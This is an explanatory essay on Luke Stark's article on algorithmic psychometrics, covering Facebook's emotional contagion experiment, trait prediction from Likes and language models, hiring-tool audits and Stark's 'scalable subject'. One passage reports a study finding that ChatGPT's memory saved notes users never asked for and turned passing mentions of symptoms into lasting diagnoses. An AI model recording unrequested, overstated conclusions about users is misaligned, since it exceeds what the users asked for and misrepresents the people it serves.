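# Luke Stark's "Algorithmic Psychometrics and the Scalable Subject" (2018)

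## What does the article argue, and what prompted it?

*Algorithmic psychometrics and the scalable subject*, by Luke Stark, was published in *Social Studies of Science* in April 2018 and examines how digital platforms use psychology. Stark argues that companies such as Facebook have absorbed psychology's techniques for measuring personality and emotion, and that they thereby produce a "scalable subject", a person whom a platform can classify, compare with others and influence through data. He opens with a controversy from 2014, when the public learned that Facebook had altered the feeds of almost 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread online.

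In 2018 Stark was a postdoctoral fellow in sociology at Dartmouth College, with a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University. He studied the history of computing and psychology, and where they overlap. The journal belongs to science and technology studies (STS), a field in which historians, sociologists and anthropologists examine how people make scientific knowledge and machines, and how these change society. Scholars in the field usually ask who built a test, for what purpose, and what people do differently once it is in use, as well as whether it is accurate. Stark takes this approach in his article, interpreting history and other people's research. He reports no experiment or data of his own.

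### Psychometrics, the Big Five and the psy sciences

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental traits and states, usually with questionnaires and tests, such as intelligence tests. Wijsen, Borsboom and Alexandrova (2021), in *Values in Psychometrics*, point out that psychometricians generally assume people differ in how much of a trait they have. If two people differ in reading ability, for example, they assume that one has more of it, not that each has a different kind. On this assumption, everyone has a place on the same scale, and a researcher can compare any two people.

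The Big Five, a widely used model of personality, describes a person by scores on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, whose initials spell OCEAN. The scores usually come from a questionnaire. The psychologists Paul Costa and Robert McCrae, whose version Stark cites, meant it to describe personality in general, not to diagnose particular disorders.

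"Psy sciences" is the sociologist Nikolas Rose's term for psychology, psychiatry and related fields. He groups them because they make minds calculable, which makes it easier for institutions to manage people.

### The emotional contagion study

Emotional contagion is the passing of an emotion from one person to another without either noticing. Psychologists had produced it in laboratories, among people who could see and hear each other. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether written posts alone could produce it. Other researchers had suggested that friends' happy posts have the opposite effect, making people miserable by comparison. Adam Kramer worked at Facebook, Jeffrey Hancock was a professor at Cornell University, and Jamie Guillory was Hancock's graduate student at the time of the experiment.

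The experiment worked through the News Feed, the page on which Facebook users see their friends' posts. Because friends post more than anyone can read, an algorithm selects about 300 of a possible 1,500 items at a typical login, according to Goel (2014), in *Facebook Tinkers With Users’ Emotions in News Feed Experiment, Stirring Outcry*. From 11 to 18 January 2012, Facebook changed that selection for 689,003 people who used the site in English. A word-counting program classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a positive list, and as negative if it contained at least one from a negative list.

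In two parallel experiments, the software left some posts by a user's friends out of the user's feed, omitting positive posts in one experiment and negative posts in the other. Each such post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out of any given view of the feed, depending on the user's ID number. A post left out of one view could appear in the next, and it stayed on the friend's own page. Private messages were unaffected.

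Each experiment had its own control group, whose members had a similar share of posts left out of their feeds at random. (Stark mentions only one control group.) One control group could not match both experiments, because positive words occurred in 46.8% of posts and negative words in only 22.4%. Leaving out a tenth of the positive posts therefore removes 4.68% of the feed, while leaving out a tenth of the negative posts removes 2.24%. About 155,000 people in each of the four groups posted during the week, and the four groups together wrote more than 122 million words.

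Kramer and colleagues then compared the share of positive and negative words in what each group wrote:

| Posts removed from the feed | Words in users' own posts | Change in share of all words (percentage points) | Per 10,000 words | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | −0.1 | 10 fewer | 0.02 |
| Positive | Negative | +0.04 | 4 more | 0.001 |
| Negative | Negative | −0.07 | 7 fewer | 0.02 |
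| Negative | Positive | +0.06 | 6 more | 0.008 |

Cohen's d, the effect size used here, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, and the largest effects in the study are a tenth of that, or 0.02. The lowest figure, 0.001, is probably a misprint, since the test statistic beside it (t = 2.71, with some 310,000 people) implies about 0.01, but the correction makes no practical difference.

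The largest effect was about one fewer positive word in every 1,000 that people wrote. Pew Research Center's *Facebook's experiment causes a lot of fuss for little result* (2014) gives the usual caution that in a sample this large, even trivial differences are statistically significant. Kramer and colleagues had already argued that small effects add up, and that at Facebook's size even the smallest would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. Their argument has some merit, because positive words made up only 3.6% of everything posted, so the drop amounts to perhaps 2 or 3% of people's positive words. They also found a bigger effect, which attracted much less attention: people whose feeds lost positive posts wrote 3.3% fewer words overall. A company that depends on its users' activity might reasonably care more about that.

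All of these figures are counts of words. The researchers did not measure feelings, although they wrote that emotional states had passed between users. The psychologist John Grohol complained to BuzzFeed News that nobody had given the users a mood questionnaire. *In defense of Facebook* (Yarkoni, 2014) sides with the company on most points but raises the same doubt. Someone whose friends are grieving may hold back a cheerful post out of tact without feeling sadder, and the effects are so small that very few such people could produce them.

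Panger, then a doctoral candidate at Berkeley, found a further problem in the design. Removing positive posts from a feed raises the share of negative posts in what remains. Based on the study's percentages, removing half of the positive posts would raise the negative share from 22% to 29%, assuming few posts contain both positive and negative words. Users who then wrote slightly more negative words may only have copied the tone of the posts they saw. Kramer and colleagues had cited this increase in negative words as evidence that mimicry could not be the whole explanation. The experiment securely shows only that the tone of a feed slightly alters the tone of what people post.

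### The outcry

The press began covering the study in the last week of June 2014, and almost all the coverage was hostile. Stark distinguishes two complaints in it, one about research ethics and one about emotion.

The ethical complaint was about consent. Kramer and colleagues had written that users gave informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they joined. But Discover reported that Facebook only changed that policy to allow research four months after the experiment ended. Cornell's review board had not assessed the experiment because it decided that the project fell outside its rules, as Facebook had carried it out for internal purposes. In a statement quoted in *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review*, Cornell stressed that Hancock and Guillory had no access to user data.

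The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published the study, responded in July with a formal notice, *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma, the editor-in-chief, explained that the journal requires authors to follow the Common Rule, the US government's policy on research with human subjects, under which informed consent and a chance to opt out are best practice in most cases. As a private company, Facebook had no duty to follow it. Verma defended the decision to publish but called it "a matter of concern" that the data collection may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and opting out. Michael Luca of Harvard Business School told *Discover* that even a university board would probably have approved the experiment, because covert research that involves no outright lie and only minor harm does not need informed consent.

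Facebook apologized only in part. Kramer wrote that the authors were sorry for the way the paper described the research and for any anxiety it had caused. Kell (2014) reported in *Facebook’s Sandberg sorta apologizes for news-feed experiment* that Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, called the experiment "poorly communicated". In October Facebook announced a new policy on research, which is among the documents collected by The Laboratorium (2014). The textbook Bit by Bit, in *Emotional Contagion*, records the argument, made by some observers, that companies still run such experiments and mainly learned to stop talking about them in public.

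The complaint about emotion interests Stark more. Hancock summed up angry users' thinking as "It's like messing with me. It's mind control." Stark uses these words as the heading of his opening section and reads them as a sign that people regard their emotions as a special part of themselves that deserves special protection. Puschmann and Bozdag (2014), in *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*, instead trace the dispute to the unequal positions of experimenters and the people who unknowingly take part. The two readings are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. Better consent procedures would partly correct the inequality but would do little about a platform that influences its users' emotions every day, with or without an experiment.

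This is why Stark can concede that the effect was small and still call the study a seminal event. It exposed something that had been going on out of sight. Kramer had explained the research as care for users' well-being. Stark adds a commercial motive, since a company that sells attention needs to know which emotions keep people away from its site. He also draws on the sociologist Jenny Davis, who argued on The Society Pages that Facebook's design shaped emotion far more than the experiment did. In 2014 the site had a Like button but no button for dislike, and positive posts outnumbered negative ones by two to one even before the experiment. Davis does not test whether the design caused this imbalance, and people may simply prefer to share good news wherever they are. Still, her argument concerns the site's permanent features, which are Stark's real subject.

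### From Galton to computational social science

Stark traces those features to a long, shared history of psychology and computing. He begins in the nineteenth century, when psychology was a new subject within philosophy departments and its practitioners hoped to gain the prestige of the established sciences by using numbers. His central figure is the British scientist Francis Galton, who in *Psychometric Experiments* (1879) defined "psychometry" as "the art of imposing measurement and number upon operations of the mind".

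Galton experimented on himself. He wrote 75 words on separate sheets of paper and, some days later, uncovered them one at a time. He started a timer when he saw a word and stopped it when about two ideas had come to him. Over four rounds, about a month apart, he had 505 ideas in 660 seconds. Only 289 were different, and 23% of the total belonged to associations that recurred in every round. He had expected much more variety, but he most wanted readers to learn that thoughts that had seemed too vague to study could be studied statistically.

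Galton and other founders of psychometrics saw such measurement as a tool for building an ideal society, in which, as Wijsen and colleagues describe, test results would help decide who should have children. Nuttgens (2023), in *Making Psychology “Count”*, adds that findings of inherited ability gave Victorian England a scientific excuse for its class hierarchy. Stark therefore calls Galton's experiments both a technical precursor and a "social analogue" of the Facebook study. The technical link is stronger, and Stark could have made more of it. Nuttgens recounts that in 1888 Galton realised that a single coefficient, the correlation, can express how closely any two variables are related, whatever their units. Data scientists depend on correlation when they infer a mood or a trait from online behaviour. The social link is looser, because Galton wanted to rank people by inherited worth, whereas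 Facebook wanted them to keep using the site.

The article jumps more than a century from Galton to 2008, with little detail on the period between. Stark states that psychology and computing have been entangled since the first electronic computers, but he mostly refers readers to other historians and his own doctoral dissertation for that history. In 2008, the journalist Chris Anderson announced "the end of theory" in *Wired*, arguing that with enough data, correlations would make explanations of human behaviour unnecessary. A year later, a group of prominent scholars made a milder case in *Science* for "computational social science", the study of society through very large digital records. They expected minute-by-minute data on whole populations to change how researchers think about behaviour. The Facebook study, by a company data scientist and two university researchers, fits that programme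 closely.

### The argument in steps

After the opening on Facebook, Stark devotes one part of the article to techniques of measurement, one to the way models shape the people they describe, and one to the buttons, icons and smartphone apps that collect emotional data. The argument that runs through them has four steps:

1. The historical claim is that psychologists have been turning minds into numbers since the nineteenth century, and that their field and computer science developed together. What platforms do with emotion continues this work.
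2. The claim about measurement is that platforms now apply psychological techniques to billions of people in the course of everyday use. The techniques range from A/B tests, which compare how randomly chosen groups react to different versions of a service, to established personality questionnaires. Stark's name for these features is "algorithmic psychometrics". He considers many of them crude, and warns that a correlation across a crowd may not hold for any one person in it.
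3. The claim about selfhood is that crude measures change people all the same. Users meet a platform's model of feeling and behaviour as a norm and adjust themselves to it, and in this way they become scalable subjects. Leaving the platform is a poor escape, because it brings isolation.
4. The claim about political influence is that the same data and tools let companies, governments and campaigns sway people cheaply and for any purpose. Stark wants STS scholars to pay renewed attention to psychology for this reason, and he calls for a politics committed to "emancipation and human flourishing".

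These claims need different kinds of support. The claim about selfhood can hold even if the measurements are inaccurate, since people may conform to a bad model as readily as to a good one. The claim about political influence needs evidence that targeting people by their psychology changes what they do. The history and a change of one word in 1,000 are not enough, and Stark offers little such evidence. He mentions Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that boasted of using personality profiles to help elect Donald Trump in 2016, only in the abstract and the conclusion, where he leaves open whether its methods worked.

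## How do platforms turn behaviour into measures of personality and emotion?

Stark applies the term "algorithmic psychometrics" to varied techniques. Some estimate one person's personality or mood, while others only show how a crowd reacts on average. The technique and its accuracy determine what a platform can know about any one user.

### A/B tests and word counts

An A/B test only compares the average behaviour of groups and doesn't score individual users. If 5.2% of the people who see a blue button click on it, and 5% of those who see a green one do, the company keeps the blue button, provided the groups are large enough that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

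Stark includes A/B tests in his account, calling them "quasi-psychological", because platforms use them to find out what holds people's attention and because users do not know they are taking part. He also cites the journalist Brian Christian, who observed that such tests treat people as interchangeable, since one stranger's reaction is used as a guide to the next one's. This is a fair complaint, but it also means that a company learns very little about individuals from an A/B test.

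Sentiment analysis sorts text by the emotion its words seem to express. The emotional contagion study used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program by the psychologist James Pennebaker and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin. LIWC looks up each word of a text in lists its makers compiled for categories such as positive emotion, then calculates the percentage of words in each category.

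The sentence "Great, not a good day" scores 40% for positive emotion and zero for negative, because two of its five words, "great" and "good", count as positive. The program does not detect the irony of "great" or connect "not" with "good". In the contagion study, the sentence would have counted as a positive post, because one positive word was enough.

Such errors matter less when researchers compare large groups, as long as irony and negation are about equally common in each. Stark mentions a 2011 study that used LIWC on Twitter posts and found daily and seasonal rhythms of mood across different cultures. A single post, or a single user with a dry sense of humour, is much harder to interpret. Pennebaker and his co-authors themselves called this kind of analysis "quite crude", as Stark points out, and warned against relying on it to find people's true selves.

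### The 2013 study of Facebook Likes

Trait prediction comes closer to psychometrics in the ordinary sense, because it gives each person a score on an established scale. Stark's main example is Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013), *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. Their data came from myPersonality, a Facebook app owned by David Stillwell, one of the authors. Its users took personality tests, and volunteers among them shared their profiles and their Likes. The analysis had three stages:

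1. The researchers built a table with a row for each of 58,466 American volunteers and a column for each of 55,814 things that people had liked, such as bands, brands and slogans. A cell contained 1 if the person had liked the thing and 0 if not. Only about 10 million of the 3.3 billion cells contained a 1.
2. They shrank the table by singular-value decomposition, a mathematical method that finds sets of Likes that tend to occur together. Each person's 55,814 ones and zeros became 100 numbers, which the researchers called components. (For a few attributes with less data, they used 30.)
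3. They entered the components into regressions, formulas that estimate an unknown quantity from known ones. Linear regression predicted quantities such as age or a trait score, and logistic regression predicted two-way divisions such as male or female. They repeatedly fitted the formulas to nine tenths of the people and tested them on the remaining tenth.

The method doesn't require a theory of why a Like predicts an attribute. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. People also don't have to reveal the attribute themselves, since fewer than 5% of the users the study labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

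Given one random person from each group, the model could tell which was which 95% of the time for Black and white Americans, 93% for men and women, and 85% for Democrats and Republicans. These figures are not the share of all users whom the model would classify correctly, and the difference matters most for small groups. The figure for gay and straight men was 88%, but only 4.3% of the men were gay by the study's definition. Even a test that classified 88% of each group correctly would be wrong about three in four of the men it labelled gay, because there are so many more straight men. Kosinski and colleagues warned that such predictions could endanger people even when incorrect.

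For personality, they reported the correlation (r) between predicted scores and questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion, and 0.30 or less for the other three traits. For satisfaction with life, it was 0.17. If scores are normally distributed, the chance that the model correctly ranks two randomly chosen people is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. This is about 64% for openness and 55% for satisfaction with life, compared with 50% for guessing.

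Stark writes that the analysis came close to predicting openness but was much less successful with the other traits. The raw correlations do not support this, since extraversion did almost as well. Openness stands out mainly when the predictions are compared with the questionnaire's own reliability. When people took the 20-question test twice, their two openness scores correlated at only 0.50, and the predictions correlated with the test scores at 0.43, which is nearly as high. For the other traits, the predictions reached roughly half the test's reliability. Kosinski and colleagues concluded that Likes are about as informative about openness as the test score. This is a low standard, because a test with a reliability of 0.50 puts two people in the same order on both occasions only two times in three.

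### Has accuracy improved?

Later research with social media data has mostly produced similar figures. In *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits*, Panfilova and Turdakov (2024) summarise two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies. One, by Azucar and colleagues, found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion, with no clear differences between traits. The other, by Marengo and Montag, found an average correlation of about 0.3, with extraversion again the highest.

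Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made prediction easier. A researcher can now give a model someone's posts and ask for Big Five scores, without first collecting thousands of test results to train on. According to *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), Peters and Matz obtained correlations of 0.29 to 0.33 this way from Facebook posts.

Marengo, Montag and Settanni (2025), in *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models*, had less success. They gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro two years of posts by 1,214 Italian Facebook users. Even after they averaged the two models' scores, the correlations with questionnaire scores were only 0.13 to 0.23. Their abstract gives 0.18 to 0.31, after a correction for the questionnaire's errors. The two models' scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.58 to 0.83. This is limited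 evidence of accuracy, because two models with the same stereotype of how extraverts write will produce similar scores whether or not the stereotype is true.

Findings from studies of speech conflict more sharply. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven language models score people's personalities from recordings of their passing thoughts or from daily video diaries. The scores' agreement with people's self-reports met or exceeded established benchmarks, such as the agreement between self-reports and other people's ratings. The University of Michigan's press summary, *Say what's on your mind*, reports more than 160 participants. It suggests that AI may understand people better than their friends and families do, but later says that the study did not test this.

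In *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, a small model, to score 518 interviews, and found almost no correlation with the speakers' questionnaire scores. They then fine-tuned another small model, GPT-4.1 mini, by training it further on four fifths of the interviews and the matching questionnaire scores. On the remaining interviews, the correlation for conscientiousness rose to about 0.7, while the correlation for openness stayed slightly below zero.

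| Source | Data and method | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosinski and colleagues | Likes, regression | 0.43 | 0.30 or less | 0.40 |
| Azucar and colleagues, in Panfilova and Turdakov | Social media data, meta-analysis | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Marengo and colleagues | Facebook posts, two language models | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, GPT-5 mini | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 |
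| Zhu and colleagues | Interviews, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini (two runs) | −0.09, −0.14 | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.39, 0.17 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Marengo and colleagues removed the influence of age and sex, which Likes predict very well and which may have made the 2013 model more accurate.

The figure of 0.72 warrants particular caution because it comes from a test on only about 100 people. The interviews also came from five different studies, of groups including firefighters, students and people with multiple sclerosis, whose interviewers asked different questions. The model may have partly learned to recognise which group a speaker belonged to, which would improve its predictions if, say, firefighters rate themselves as more conscientious than students do.

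The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement between studies. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Chawota, Speer and colleagues, 2026) found that questions designed to draw out a particular trait gave better scores than general ones, and that fine-tuned models did best and those not trained for the task did worst. None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026, so asking a model without fine-tuning it may work better now. But predictions are usually checked against a short questionnaire, and its errors limit how accurate any prediction can appear.

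### The audit of two hiring tools

Companies sell personality scores to employers. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, examined two such tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, which estimate personality from a CV or an online profile. They used the documents of 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University. The audit tested only whether a tool gave the same person the same scores each time, not whether the scores were accurate. By a common standard in psychometrics, two measurements should correlate at 0.80 or more for comparing groups and at 0.90 or more for decisions about individuals.

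Crystal's scores changed with the file format. When the auditors submitted the same CVs as PDFs and as plain text, the correlations between the two sets of scores were as low as 0.82, and a few people's scores for "steadiness" roughly doubled or halved. Humantic AI passed this test, but both tools failed when the auditors compared scores from people's CVs with scores from their LinkedIn profiles. The correlations were 0.23 to 0.53 for Crystal and as low as 0.09 for Humantic AI, although Humantic AI's two sets of scores were four months apart.

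The companies treated a CV and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable, although the two contain different information. The audit covers the tools as they were in 2020 and 2021, when an applicant's apparent personality could depend on which document the employer uploaded. The companies may have improved the tools since.

Consistency alone would not have been enough either. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025), an earlier study of the interviews in the table, found that a language model gave nearly the same scores each time it read an interview. Yet no model's scores correlated with the speakers' own answers at more than 0.27.

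### Phones and emotional labels

Digital phenotyping means inferring people's mental or physical states from smartphone sensors, typing, voice and other device data. A phenotype is an organism's observable characteristics. The biologist Richard Dawkins extended the idea to include an animal's effects on its surroundings, such as a beaver's dam, and in 2015 doctors at Harvard Medical School extended it again to include people's use of technology. The best-known advocate of digital phenotyping was Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, who hoped it would make psychiatric diagnosis more objective.

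Stark's example is Ginger.io, an app for people with conditions such as depression and bipolar disorder. It collected data on a user's movements, location, and use of apps and text messages. Its algorithms used this data to work out what was normal for that user and alerted a care provider when the pattern changed. The app compared users with their own past behaviour, whereas a personality test compares people with each other.

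It is hard to infer a change in mood from a change in behaviour. Someone who stays at home for a week may be depressed, or may have flu or a deadline. Stark objects that the idea's promoters assumed that illness shows itself in regular, recognisable signs, and that devices record these signs reliably and impartially. He does not examine the clinical evidence. His main complaint about Ginger.io is that it accustoms patients and doctors to constant surveillance, whether or not its algorithms work.

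Insel later helped lead Mindstrong, a start-up that tried to detect changes in mental health from how people typed and swiped on their phones. It closed in 2023, but companies fail for many reasons, so its closure is not enough to show whether the method works.

Studies of speech have produced some encouraging results. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries* reports that language models' ratings of short audio diaries correlated at 0.42, on average, with people's own reports of psychiatric symptoms. Judgements by friends, relatives and clinicians agree with self-reports about equally well. But keeping a diary takes some effort, and much of the appeal of digital phenotyping was that phones would collect the data unnoticed.

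Facebook also collected emotional data with hardly any inference, by getting users to label emotions themselves. In 2013 it let people attach a "feeling" to their own posts, chosen from more than 200 small faces. In 2016 it added Reactions, a handful of faces beside the Like button that users could click to respond to other people's posts. Each click gives Facebook a named emotion linked to a time and a post. Stark quotes a TechCrunch columnist who noticed that people who pick a feeling from a menu, instead of writing it out, are sorting data for Facebook.

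These labels partly avoid LIWC's trouble with irony, but they record what users want others to see. A sad face under a death notice may be simple courtesy. Even so, Facebook's ranking algorithm gave a Reaction five times the weight of a Like from 2017 when choosing which posts to show, according to internal documents that became public in 2021. Facebook cut the weight of the angry face to zero in 2020, after its staff found that posts that attracted it were especially likely to contain misinformation. This is good evidence, which appeared after Stark wrote, for his view that emotional data shape what people see. It also shows that a platform can use emotional data in this way without measuring anyone's feelings accurately.

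### Do the scores measure anything?

Stark also has an objection that would stand even if the scores became more accurate. Psychology textbooks warn that a rating scale, which should be only a first step in diagnosis, can change what both patient and clinician believe about the patient. They come to treat the description as a fact, an error known as reification. A clinician can at least notice the mistake by talking to the patient, but Stark fears that digital systems will repeat it for millions of people.

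ChatGPT may be a current example, since it keeps notes about its users for later conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 179,057 conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Users had not explicitly asked for over 95% of the notes, and the system tended to turn passing mentions of symptoms into permanent diagnoses. For example, it might record someone who mentions a few nights of poor sleep as having insomnia.

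Some psychologists doubt that even a good questionnaire measures anything. In *Statistics is not measurement*, Uher (2025) argues that measurement requires a traceable connection between a number and the thing it stands for, and that psychometrics cannot provide one. Researchers typically code "strongly disagree" as 1 and "neither disagree nor agree" as 3, and Uher asks why having no opinion should count as more of something than strong disagreement. The coding is less arbitrary than this suggests, because people who choose the middle answer to "I am talkative" probably do talk more than those who strongly disagree. But Uher's main point, that scores may predict what people do without justifying any conclusion about what is going on in their minds, is harder to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their own work predicts self-reported scores and does not measure personality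 directly.

Many psychometricians could accept this with little discomfort. According to Wijsen and colleagues, psychometricians value a model's usefulness above its truth and often treat traits as convenient summaries of data. Between 2000 and 2019, the field's leading journal, *Psychometrika*, published only one original article on validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure.

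Defenders of trait prediction can therefore reply that scores need only be useful, and that modest accuracy is useful across large groups. The language models' scores in the study by Wright and colleagues also helped to predict daily behaviour and mental health. Suppose a company selects a million people whom a model rates as above average in extraversion, and the model's ratings correlate with questionnaire scores at 0.30. If scores are normally distributed, about 600,000 of these people would score above average on the questionnaire, compared with 500,000 in a random million. An advertiser might gladly pay for the extra 100,000 if messages designed for extraverts work on them. The other 400,000 would be mislabelled, and most of them would probably never find out.

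## What does Stark mean by a "scalable subject"?

Stark's scalable subject is a person who can "shift herself or be shifted" from one kind of scale to another. He argues that scale concerns the steps or ratios by which people compare things, whatever their size. He rejects the Silicon Valley sense of the word, in which a service that works "at scale" can handle a very large number of users. "Subject" is a term from social theory for a person whose sense of self comes partly from institutions and ideas.

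### Scales and hooks

Stark has four kinds of scale in mind, all standard in statistics:

- A nominal scale sorts things into named categories with no order, such as "sad" and "angry".
- An ordinal scale puts things in order without showing how far apart they are, like the places in a race.
- An interval scale has equal steps but no true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius is ten degrees warmer than ten, but not twice as hot.
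- A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so that one quantity can be twice another. Counts of words are an example.

He takes the list from the anthropologist Jane Guyer, whose book *Marginal Gains* (2004) is about money and trade in Atlantic Africa. Guyer argued that people link different scales through "hooks", without reducing them to a common unit. For example, someone who spends more on a wedding present for a close friend than on one for a colleague is linking price to closeness, without treating friendship as a sum of money.

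Stark gives no worked example of a person moving between scales, so this one is invented. Maya writes on Facebook, "Our old dog died today and the house feels empty," and picks "sad" from the menu of feelings, which puts her post on a nominal scale. A program then counts the negative words. If its list includes "died" and "empty", the post scores two words in ten, or 20%, on a ratio scale. The platform could then compare Maya with everyone else who posted that day and find that she was more negative than 95% of them. This ranking puts her on an ordinal scale and no longer includes the dog's death.

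In the last step, the average mood of Facebook's users reaches Maya through her feed, where cheerful posts outnumber sad ones. She may decide that people here are expected to be upbeat, and adjust her next post to match. Stark borrows the phrase "ambient sentiment" from the media scholar Mark Andrejevic for this aggregate mood, and argues that users encounter it as "a norm against which they should perform". Stark's ideal scalable subject makes this adjustment in advance, because she already knows which feelings suit the platform and how to express them in a form it can process.

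Guyer's hooks do not fit all of this well, because they keep the two scales distinct, while a platform's software often merges them. When Facebook counted one Reaction as five Likes, for example, it used a common unit, which Guyer's hooks lack.

### Averages and individuals

Stark's own example of a hook is the A/B test, which he describes as "shifting individual subjects from one scale to another". This is a poor example, because an A/B test produces a score for each group but not for Maya. The result can still affect her, since the company will probably give everyone the winning design, but that is different from measuring her. Predicting traits from Likes would have been a better example, because it turns a person's Likes into a score for that person on, say, extraversion.

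Stark doesn't keep to his own definition. He writes of the platform "scaling up" from individuals to the mass, which uses the sense of size he had rejected. In his conclusion he also calls words, physiological data and images different "scales", but these are formats of data, and any of them could be the basis for a category, a rank or a percentage. The concept is clearest when it means only converting one kind of description of a person into another.

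Stark is more convincing when he warns of the ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that a relationship found between groups also holds between individuals. Suppose depression is more common in cities where people post more sad words. It doesn't follow that the people posting them are depressed, since they may be worried friends of those who are.

The warning applies to measures of a crowd's mood, but less clearly to trait prediction. Kosinski and colleagues worked with data about individuals throughout, so their predictions were uncertain but not fallacious in this sense. In *Artificial intelligence and the conjectural sciences* (2023), Stark uses the term more broadly, for the assumption that what is likely across many cases will happen in any one of them. An employer who treats an applicant's predicted score as a fact makes this mistake. Statisticians would more often call this ignoring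 the margin of error.

### From data double to scalable subject

Stark presents the scalable subject as a refinement of the "data double". The sociologists Kevin Haggerty and Richard Ericson used that term in 2000 for the version of a person that surveillance systems assemble from scattered records. Maya's credit file and shopping history are part of her data double, even if she never sees them.

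Stark adds two things to the idea of the data double. The first is movement between kinds of scale. The second, and more important, is that the double comes back to the person as "a model with which to conform or suffer". A data double can harm Maya without changing her, for instance if a bank uses it to refuse her a loan. She becomes a scalable subject when she begins to feel, or at least to express herself, in the platform's terms.

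He also draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who argued in 1990 that "control societies" were replacing an older order in which schools, factories and prisons supervised people in enclosed places. In control societies, control is continuous and adjustable, and institutions treat people as "dividuals", bundles of data that can be split up and recombined. Deleuze's argument helps explain why Stark stresses flexibility. An old-fashioned intelligence test gave a person one score that might last for years, whereas a platform can measure Maya again with every click.

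Stark relies on the sociologist Donald MacKenzie for the idea of performativity, which is that a model can change what it describes. Michel Callon, another sociologist, had argued in 1998 that economics helps to shape the economy it describes, and MacKenzie developed the argument in studies of finance. His best-known case is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell something later at a fixed price. As traders began to use the formula to decide what to pay, market prices moved closer to it. Stark quotes MacKenzie's point that a model built into routines and devices can affect even people "ignorant of its very existence". He infers that psychological models can standardise people even if they describe them badly, and he treats the crudeness of LIWC as both a technical defect and part of how it shapes users.

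Performativity carries over fairly well from finance to what people express in public, because public expression, like a market, consists of people's own actions. Extending it to what they feel requires separate evidence. A price is whatever traders agree to pay, so they can make a formula true by following it, but Maya can't make herself cheerful simply by writing cheerful posts. The incentives also differ, since traders had money at stake, while a user who ignores the prevailing mood may lose only a few Likes.

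Stark's contrast between platforms and the older psy sciences raises a further difficulty. In Nikolas Rose's account, psychologists made people knowable by establishing how they resembled and differed from one another. Stark adds that people on platforms must understand themselves through algorithmic comparisons that "often seem tenuous or incomprehensible". But it is hard to conform to a norm you can't understand. Few people would guess that liking curly fries had anything to do with their intelligence score, let alone change their tastes because of it. If users do adjust themselves, they are more likely to respond to things they can see, such as buttons, menus and other people's posts, than to hidden models of their traits.

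### The double bind

Stark argues that people can't easily opt out. Any use of a platform gives it some data and exposes the user to its norms, while staying away means "social and emotional isolation". He calls this a double bind. If Maya posts about her dog, she adds to Facebook's data on sadness, but if she doesn't, she may get no condolences.

Stark presents no evidence about how isolated people become when they leave, which presumably depends on how else their friends keep in touch. People can also stay and participate less fully. Stark notes that only a small percentage of users ever labelled their posts with a feeling. He also mentions Go Rando, a browser extension by the artist Ben Grosser that picks a Reaction at random, so Facebook learns little about the user's mood from the click. These choices make the dilemma less severe but don't remove it, because a program can still count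 the words in Maya's posts, and she still sees everyone else's posts.

### When an algorithm tells people how they feel

Stark doesn't directly measure in the article whether people come to understand themselves differently. Other researchers have come closer by showing people readings of their own emotions and asking for their reactions. But these experiments test a more obvious influence than the one Stark describes, since Facebook doesn't show Maya her sadness score.

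In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), researchers showed 64 people readings of their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Such readings indicate that someone is aroused, but not whether the arousal is pleasant. The system presented the same kind of data as a sign of being "alert and engaged", as a sign of being "stressed", or without any interpretation. The wording significantly influenced the emotions people reported. Some participants overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had privileged information about their feelings. This is good evidence that a label can change how people interpret an ambiguous state, but it concerns their immediate reports, not a lasting change in how they see themselves.

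Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, went further and used a system with no accuracy at all. They asked 12 people to write about three recent emotional events while an "E-meter" supposedly judged how positive the writing was. The needle moved at random whenever someone typed a word of more than four letters, with a slow drift up or down. The median accuracy rating was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". One participant excused the meter's errors by saying "I did not give it enough to work with."

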